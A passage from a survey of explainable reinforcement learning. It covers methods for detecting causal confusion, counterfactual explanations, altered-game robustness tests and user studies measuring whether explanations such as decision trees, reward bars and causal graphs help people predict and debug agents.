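*Causal confusion* is reliance on a correlation that does not hold in every situation the agent may face. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, search for it as follows:

1. Find critical states, meaning those with a higher value than any state the agent can reach from them in one step. These tend to come just before a large reward.
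2. Train a second network with different sets of inputs hidden, so that it learns a separate policy for each set.
3. In each critical state, set one input to a new value. Keep the changes that create a state the agent has rarely or never met.
4. Run the agent and the other policies from there for a few steps. Flag the state if the agent does much worse than a policy that ignores some of its inputs.

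The comparison in step 4 is needed because a change may make the task impossible, for example by moving the goal out of reach. Every policy would then fail, so the agent's failure would not be a sign of confusion.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested the method on a taxi that carries passengers across a grid. They added an input describing the passenger, which usually predicted the destination, and scrambled the destination input during training so that the taxi had to rely on the description. The method flagged four of 16 critical states, and in all four the taxi was about to drop off a passenger. In a second test, a car had learned to copy the vehicle in front and ignore the traffic light. The method flagged the case where the light was red and the vehicle in front drove through it.

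The experimenters had created both faults on purpose, and they examined the flagged states by hand. The method may also require a lot of computation when there are many inputs, because the number of possible subsets doubles with each extra input. The taxi's five inputs have 32 subsets, and Gajcin and Dusparic tried four of them.

### Making familiar games easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) found faults in Atari agents that nobody had put there on purpose. They altered the games while the games were running, mostly to make them easier, because a lower score in a harder game might only reflect the difficulty. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one variation all the cars stand still.

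Deep agents usually performed much worse on altered versions of 15 games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half its performance on ten. People who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes improved on 13 of the altered ones, did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man. They always played the altered version last, so practice may explain some of their improvement, but not why the agents got worse.

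The SCoBots agents, whose decision trees use named objects as inputs, lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. Colour changes hardly affected agents of this kind, but many gameplay changes did affect them.

A fall in score shows that the policy depended on something in the original game, but not what it depended on. An agent that fails when the cars are stationary may have used their movement to time its steps, or its network may respond badly to an unfamiliar image. Researchers have to alter the game in other ways to distinguish between these explanations.

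*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) makes such follow-up tests easier by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so that researchers can change the rules with a few lines of code. Agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games mostly scored lower on altered versions, including simplified ones. The team warns that some alterations change the objective or the best strategy, which makes the comparison ambiguous.

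### The nearest state with a different choice

An experiment can also look for a change that would reverse a single decision, rather than test a hypothesis about the whole policy. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a state, preferably close to the real one, in which the agent would choose differently. For example, a car that swerved might have braked if the next lane had been occupied. Running the policy on the altered state can confirm the claim. However, the altered state may never be able to occur, or may differ from the real one in too many respects to be informative.

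*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) released a software library called EARL with four ways of finding such states. GANterfactual-RL trains a network on recorded play to turn a state where the agent takes one action into a state where it takes another. The other three are versions of a method called RACCER, which looks for reachable states. RACCER counts the actions needed to get to the new state, and favours paths that the agent's policy is likely to take and results that do not depend on luck. Two states that look alike can still be many actions apart. For example, a car on the other side of a motorway barrier is only a few metres away from where it was, but getting there may take several kilometres of driving.

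The agent used to test the methods moves bikes between five stations in a simulated bike-sharing scheme. It has 38 inputs and chooses which station to take bikes from, which station to send them to and how many to move.

| Method | How it searches | Time per explanation | Inputs changed | Plausible states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GANterfactual-RL | Generates a new state | Under 1 ms, after 14 to 16 hours of training | 69% | 82% |
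| RACCER-HTS | Tree search over future actions | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | Evolutionary search over future actions | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | Evolutionary search over different past actions | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

A state counted as plausible if it met three conditions, one of which was that no station held more bikes than its capacity. Even the method best at keeping changes small altered 31% of the inputs, or about 12 of the 38. An operator who learns that the agent would have acted differently if 12 numbers had been different still doesn't know which of them mattered. The test also accepted any different action, so sending seven bikes instead of six would count. The explanations are therefore poor at showing why the agent chose one action rather than a particular alternative. Gajcin and colleagues have not yet tested them on users.

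### Would it have turned out differently?

Running the policy on another state shows what the agent would choose there. If chance played a part in a past episode, it is harder to say how that episode would have ended after a different action.

Suppose a car meets a deer on a narrow road and can pass it on the left or the right. All records and experiments show that each choice leads to a collision half the time. If one car passed safely on the left, would it also have been safe on the right?

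Let $U$ be a hidden coin flip, 0 or 1, and let $Y=1$ mean that the car gets past safely. Two causal models fit the evidence:

| Model | Passing on the left | Passing on the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same outcome | $Y=U$ | $Y=U$ |
| Opposite outcome | $Y=U$ | $Y=1-U$ |

In the first model, $U$ might be the grip of the tyres, which matters equally on both sides. In the second, it might be which way the deer jumps. The car was safe on the left, so $U$ was 1. Under the first model, it would also have been safe on the right, but under the second it would have hit the deer there.

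Both models predict 50% for each side in any experiment, so more data would only confirm that figure. Nobody can repeat the same real encounter between the car and the deer. A simulator can replay the episode with the same random seed, but the result depends on how the programmer turned random numbers into outcomes.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four outcomes. Their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. A program gives each outcome a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 equal in length to its probability, draws a random number and returns the outcome whose stretch contains it. Suppose outcome 2 occurred. If the program arranges the stretches in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the alternative action would have led to outcome 3. If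 a second program swaps the last two stretches, the alternative would have led to outcome 4, even though the probabilities are identical in both programs.

Outcome 3 is a strange answer, because the alternative action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. To rule out such answers, Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called *counterfactual stability*. If outcome $i$ occurred, the alternative action could have led to outcome $j$ only if

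$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j}>\frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

where $p$ is an outcome's probability under the action taken and $p'$ its probability under the alternative. The ratio is 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the condition excludes outcome 3 and allows outcome 4.

They then introduce a model that satisfies the condition:

$$Y=\arg\max_j\,(\log p_j+g_j)$$

Each outcome's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number $g_j$ from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The outcome with the highest score occurs. To answer a counterfactual question, one draws sets of random numbers consistent with the observed outcome, keeps them fixed, and replaces $p$ with $p'$. In the example, this gives a 77% chance of outcome 2 again and a 23% chance of outcome 4.

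In the example of the car and the deer, the probabilities are the same on both sides, so the scores are also the same. Under the Gumbel-max assumption, the car would therefore have been safe on the right. The assumption always leads to the first model, which is wrong if the danger depends on which way the deer jumps. Oberst and Sontag stress that no data can test the assumption.

They use it to find cases for experts to review. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they trained a policy on 1,000 patient records that left out blood glucose and diabetes. Standard estimates rated the new policy above the one used to treat the patients, although it was worse, and the counterfactual estimate was just as optimistic. But they also used the counterfactuals to pick out the 10% of patients who had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. The full record of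 one such patient showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because its data did not include glucose.

A counterfactual needs no such assumption if the alternative action leads to the same outcome whatever happens by chance, because every model that fits the data then predicts the same outcome. RACCER selects for results that do not depend on chance, which favours counterfactuals of this kind.

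### What the experimenter needs

These experiments don't change the policy, so they don't reduce its return, but they require control over the environment. Gajcin and colleagues had to modify the bike simulator so that it could start from any chosen state. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues could change the Atari games only by overwriting values in the games' memory, because the source code is not public. On a real road, many of the most informative situations would be too dangerous to stage.

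An experiment also needs a hypothesis. Langosco and colleagues could distinguish "go right" from "go to the wall" only because they had thought of both, and they note that other goals might explain some of their results equally well. Readable policies can suggest hypotheses. In Pong, a decision tree gave researchers the idea of hiding the opponent's paddle.

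## Do these explanations help people predict and correct agents?

Delfosse and colleagues read a decision tree they had produced themselves and learned why their Pong agent won. To find out whether an explanation helps anyone else, researchers have to give it to people who did not design it and test what those people can then do.

### What the studies measure

Studies usually ask participants to predict what the agent will do next, and compare people who saw explanations with people who did not. Other studies ask participants to work out an action by hand from the policy, name the agent's goal or describe how it decides. Participants can also judge which of two agents is better. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes one such study, in which Huang and colleagues compared two driving agents with different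 amounts of training. After seeing how the agents behaved in critical situations, such as heavy traffic, people put more trust in the one with more training. This difference was informative because that agent deserved more trust, whereas a general rise in trust could simply mean that an explanation was reassuring.

Many studies also ask people to rate explanations, and some do little else. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 people compared example explanations and preferred those that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. Designers can learn from such answers what people like, but people can like an explanation and still misunderstand the agent. For example, a passenger may be satisfied to hear that a car swerved because swerving was safer. If the car really swerved to go faster, the passenger will wrongly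 expect it to stay behind the next lorry whenever swerving is risky.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that ratings of confidence or understanding record people's opinions and cannot show whether an explanation works for a given problem. It says researchers should measure what people do, such as how they debug an agent or work alongside one, and use ratings as a supplement. *XRL-Bench* (2024) adds that relying heavily on human judgement can reward persuasiveness, because people tend to favour simple explanations. It measures fidelity and stability by computer instead, which avoids that bias but doesn't show whether people can use the explanation.

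### Naming the agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that ratings can mislead, in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants saw explanations of an agent's decision and chose which goal it was pursuing. Each participant answered four questions for each type of explanation, and guessing would get 25% right.

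| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar moment from training | A video of the agent playing on from there | 53.0% |
| Temporal reward decomposition | A description and plot of the reward expected at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | An image of the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

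Towers and Du had helped to develop temporal reward decomposition a year earlier. It beat guessing mainly because participants identified one goal, losing a life, 50.5% of the time. This was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could recognize it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

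Participants also rated how easy the task was and how well they understood each explanation. Neither rating correlated with how often they were right. They were generally overconfident. Their confidence correlated with their accuracy for the videos, but when they saw only the next action, their more confident answers were less often correct.

The explanations differed in medium as well as content, so the study can't separate the benefit of seeing the agent's future from the benefit of watching a video. It does show that people can believe they understand an agent when they don't.

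### Working through a tree by hand

Studies of readable policies usually test whether people can trace what the policies would do. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for cart-pole: a decision tree, a list of rules and a small neural network. The participants traced what each policy would do in given states, then rated how interpretable and usable it was. The network had no activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers, so it was easier to trace than most networks. Kohler and colleagues used running time as a proxy for this kind of human test.

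*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) used driving policies that set a car's acceleration and decided whether to change lanes. Participants worked out both outputs in three situations for each of three formats: a tree, the tree's rules written as a paragraph, and a neural network. They were faster and more accurate with the tree and the paragraph than with the neural network, and they also rated both as more interpretable. The advantage appeared in both traffic settings.

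We would expect people to find it easier to follow a few tests than to work through a network's multiplications. Tracing single decisions also does not show that people understand the policy as a whole, which Lipton treats as a separate sense of simulatability.

The best format also depends on the reader. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) asked 231 people to predict an agent's decisions from a tree, a program or one of two kinds of text. Overall, people with trees answered an estimated 1.3 more questions correctly than people with one kind of text, and 1.1 more than people with the other. But among participants with little computer science experience, those given text predicted better than those given trees or programs. A tree that engineers find readable may therefore be the wrong format for the public. Writing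 the tree out as a paragraph might help, since that format also did well in the driving study.

### Reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people, none of whom had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one quarter of the map at each turn. The agent had a separate Q-value for each of six types of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort or to a friendly one. Participants saw reward bars showing these values, saliency maps, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's target and then saw its choice with whatever explanations their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas.

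People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, the evidence was stronger for reward bars (p = 0.012) than for saliency maps (p = 0.086).

The predictions gave a different picture. No group clearly improved over the 14 decisions, and the most helpful explanation changed with the situation:

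- At four decisions, at least 75% of the people with no explanation were right anyway.
- At three others, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. A participant with both tried to combine the agent's health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the enemies' health, and guessed wrong.
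- At another decision, everyone who saw only reward bars was wrong. The choice depended on the agent's own health, which the saliency maps could reveal.

People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. At every decision, the two explanations together added more time than they did separately. The 2020 paper measured mental effort with a standard questionnaire and found it disproportionately high in this group. So the people who could best describe the agent were sometimes the worst at predicting it, and using only one of these tests would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

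Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people to identify agents' priorities. For example, participants judged whether a driving agent gave more weight to speed or to changing lanes, or was indifferent. After screening, 127 people took part in a highway study and 159 in a Pac-Man study. Half the conditions showed reward bars. Participants saw either typical moments or moments that a method called HIGHLIGHTS had selected because the choice of action mattered a great deal.

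Reward bars improved people's answers in both studies, with p-values below 0.02 in the highway study and below 0.001 in the Pac-Man study. Selecting important moments helped only in Pac-Man, and only without the bars. One highway agent had received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. With bars, people judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time if they saw selected moments and 44% if they saw typical ones. Without bars, they were correct 26% and 18% of the time, both below the one in three expected from guessing.

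These results need some care because the bars came close to displaying the answer. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. In Pac-Man, they also used the agents' Q-values to help decide which answers were correct, so the bars showed part of the information used to decide them. They trained the agents with HRA, whose component values can each assume a different future policy, so the bars could show which rewards had the greatest weight without correctly predicting what the agent would earn.

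Satisfaction did not follow performance here either. On the highway, ratings were about the same in every condition. In Pac-Man, average ratings were between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7 both for people with bars and for people who only watched videos of important moments, although people with bars did much better on the task.

### Causal chains

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* reports an experiment with 120 people, split equally into four groups. They watched five short clips of an agent playing StarCraft II and could ask why it had, or had not, taken an action. One group received causal explanations from an action influence model. Another received a more detailed version that included lower-level actions. A third was told which variables an action was likely to increase, and the last received no explanations. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's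 next action, scoring 2 points for each correct prediction and 1 for each "I don't know".

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | p-value compared with no explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 10.90 | 0.006 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 0.097 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.930 |
| None | 8.53 | – |

The causal group also did better than the group with relevant variables (p = 0.034). (This p-value comes from the paper's table of comparisons. The paper's text swaps it with the one for no explanation.) Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8, only slightly below the average of 8.53 without explanations. When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", the means barely changed. These means correspond to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with causal explanations and 4.2 with none, a gain of a little over one prediction.

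People rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than explanations using relevant variables. They predicted better with the causal explanations but did not report significantly better understanding. No explanation significantly affected trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case more trust would have been a bad result.

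Better predictions do not prove that the explanations described the agent's reasons, because the explanations also taught people how depots, barracks and soldiers depend on one another. That knowledge would help them predict any competent player. Participants' experience of StarCraft II did not correlate with their scores, which is some evidence against this interpretation, but the version in the experiment differed from the standard game. A fairer test would include a group that learned the same facts about the game without an explanation of the agent.

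*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports a study with 90 participants and three scenarios built with StarCraft II. A distal explanation also names a later action that the current one makes possible. Each participant saw all three scenarios, with a different type of explanation in each, and answered four questions per scenario. In the first two scenarios, they predicted the agent's action. In the third, they controlled part of the map and chose the action that would best help the agent complete a building project.

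| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(For causal explanations in the first scenario, the published table gives 53% in one row and 50% in another. The reported test result fits 53%.)

Distal explanations did significantly better than none in every scenario, but better than causal ones only in the building task. The later action may have mattered so much there because a person who has to help an agent needs to know what it is preparing to do. The evidence that causal explanations help was weaker than before. They did significantly better than none only in the fighting scenario, and only on a test that treated one person's four answers as if they came from four people. A comparison between people gave a p-value of 0.056. Ratings in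 the building task also favored distal explanations, with 42% of people giving them the top mark for understanding, compared with 19% for causal ones.

In a study they call exploratory, Zhang and colleagues tested CausalXRL on eight strategy-game players, each with more than seven years' experience. The players predicted what would happen a few steps later in MicroRTS, sometimes with a local causal graph and sometimes with Shapley values and the chance to look back through earlier states. They answered correctly eight times out of eight with the graph and four times out of eight without it. If all 16 answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. One player needed the experimenter to explain two arrows in the graph, which showed heavy and ranged units each reducing the other.

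### Comparisons or complete explanations?

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) found that people often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones, which mention only the differences between two options. The complete explanations were never worse, at least when they were reasonably short. People tend to ask why an agent did one thing rather than another, but a contrastive answer can leave out what the two options have in common, and some participants may need that information to understand the difference. For example, a passenger told only that the left lane was clearer still has to know that there was a lorry ahead.

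*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) had more success with "why not" questions about teams of agents. Participants saw a map on which the team had failed a task and an explanation of which conditions the team had not met. They then used a second map to predict whether the team would behave differently. They made better predictions with the new explanations than with those from a baseline method, and rated the new ones higher even though they were more complex. The baseline described each agent separately and left out how the agents depended on one another, so the benefit may have come from the extra information.

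In both studies, people did well with fuller explanations, whereas Anderson and colleagues' participants struggled when given two explanations at once. They had to combine bars for each possible target with several heat maps, under a time limit, and work out for themselves which of these mattered, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Which benefits recur?

Explanations helped most when the question was close to what they showed. Trees helped people trace a decision, reward bars helped them rank rewards, and distal explanations helped them prepare for the agent's later action. The benefits were smaller or less reliable when people had to make a further inference, such as working out a goal from a single action or predicting a target from six types of reward.

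The tasks were also small. Madumal and colleagues' first StarCraft II agent had four actions and nine variables, and Anderson and colleagues' agent always chose among four targets. Participants had a few minutes to two hours to learn about an agent, whereas an engineer or operator might work with one for months.

In familiar settings, people can also use common sense to predict what an agent will do. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, avoided this by disguising the environment. Her robot taxi lost points for driving through mud, but participants saw the mud as yellow squares, so they had to learn from the robot's behaviour that it should avoid them. She was testing demonstrations of behaviour, but disguising the environment would also make it clearer what people learn from a tree, a reward bar or a causal graph.

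### Finding a real fault

Eight participants in the reward-bar study noticed that the agent predicted large penalties for damaging friendly forts and cities even when it was attacking an enemy, a flaw nobody had planted. Anderson and colleagues traced this to training with Sarsa. After exploration had stopped, the agent's learned values still allowed for accidental attacks on its own side.

All eight had seen reward bars. The bars revealed a fault that people would not have found just by watching the agent, because after training it seemed to attack its own side only when it had no other target. But if the four groups were about equal in size, only around one in eight of the people who saw the bars mentioned the fault, and participants had not been asked to look for faults.

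Researchers can measure detection more directly by planting faults in agents. Anderson and colleagues (2020) describe an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues added "hint" pixels to Atari games so that some agents learned to rely on them. Saliency maps appeared to help people without AI training recognise those agents. This case favours saliency maps because the fault was visible as a highlighted patch in the wrong place. In Pong, a map that highlighted the ball and both paddles showed no such sign of a fault.

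Correcting a fault also takes more than finding it. Kohler and colleagues knew the code of their Pong program when they replaced the opponent's height with the ball's, and they could rerun the game to check the result. The eight participants had explained the agent's excessive caution in their own words, but correcting it would have required knowing that the values came from Sarsa and retraining the agent without counting its accidents.
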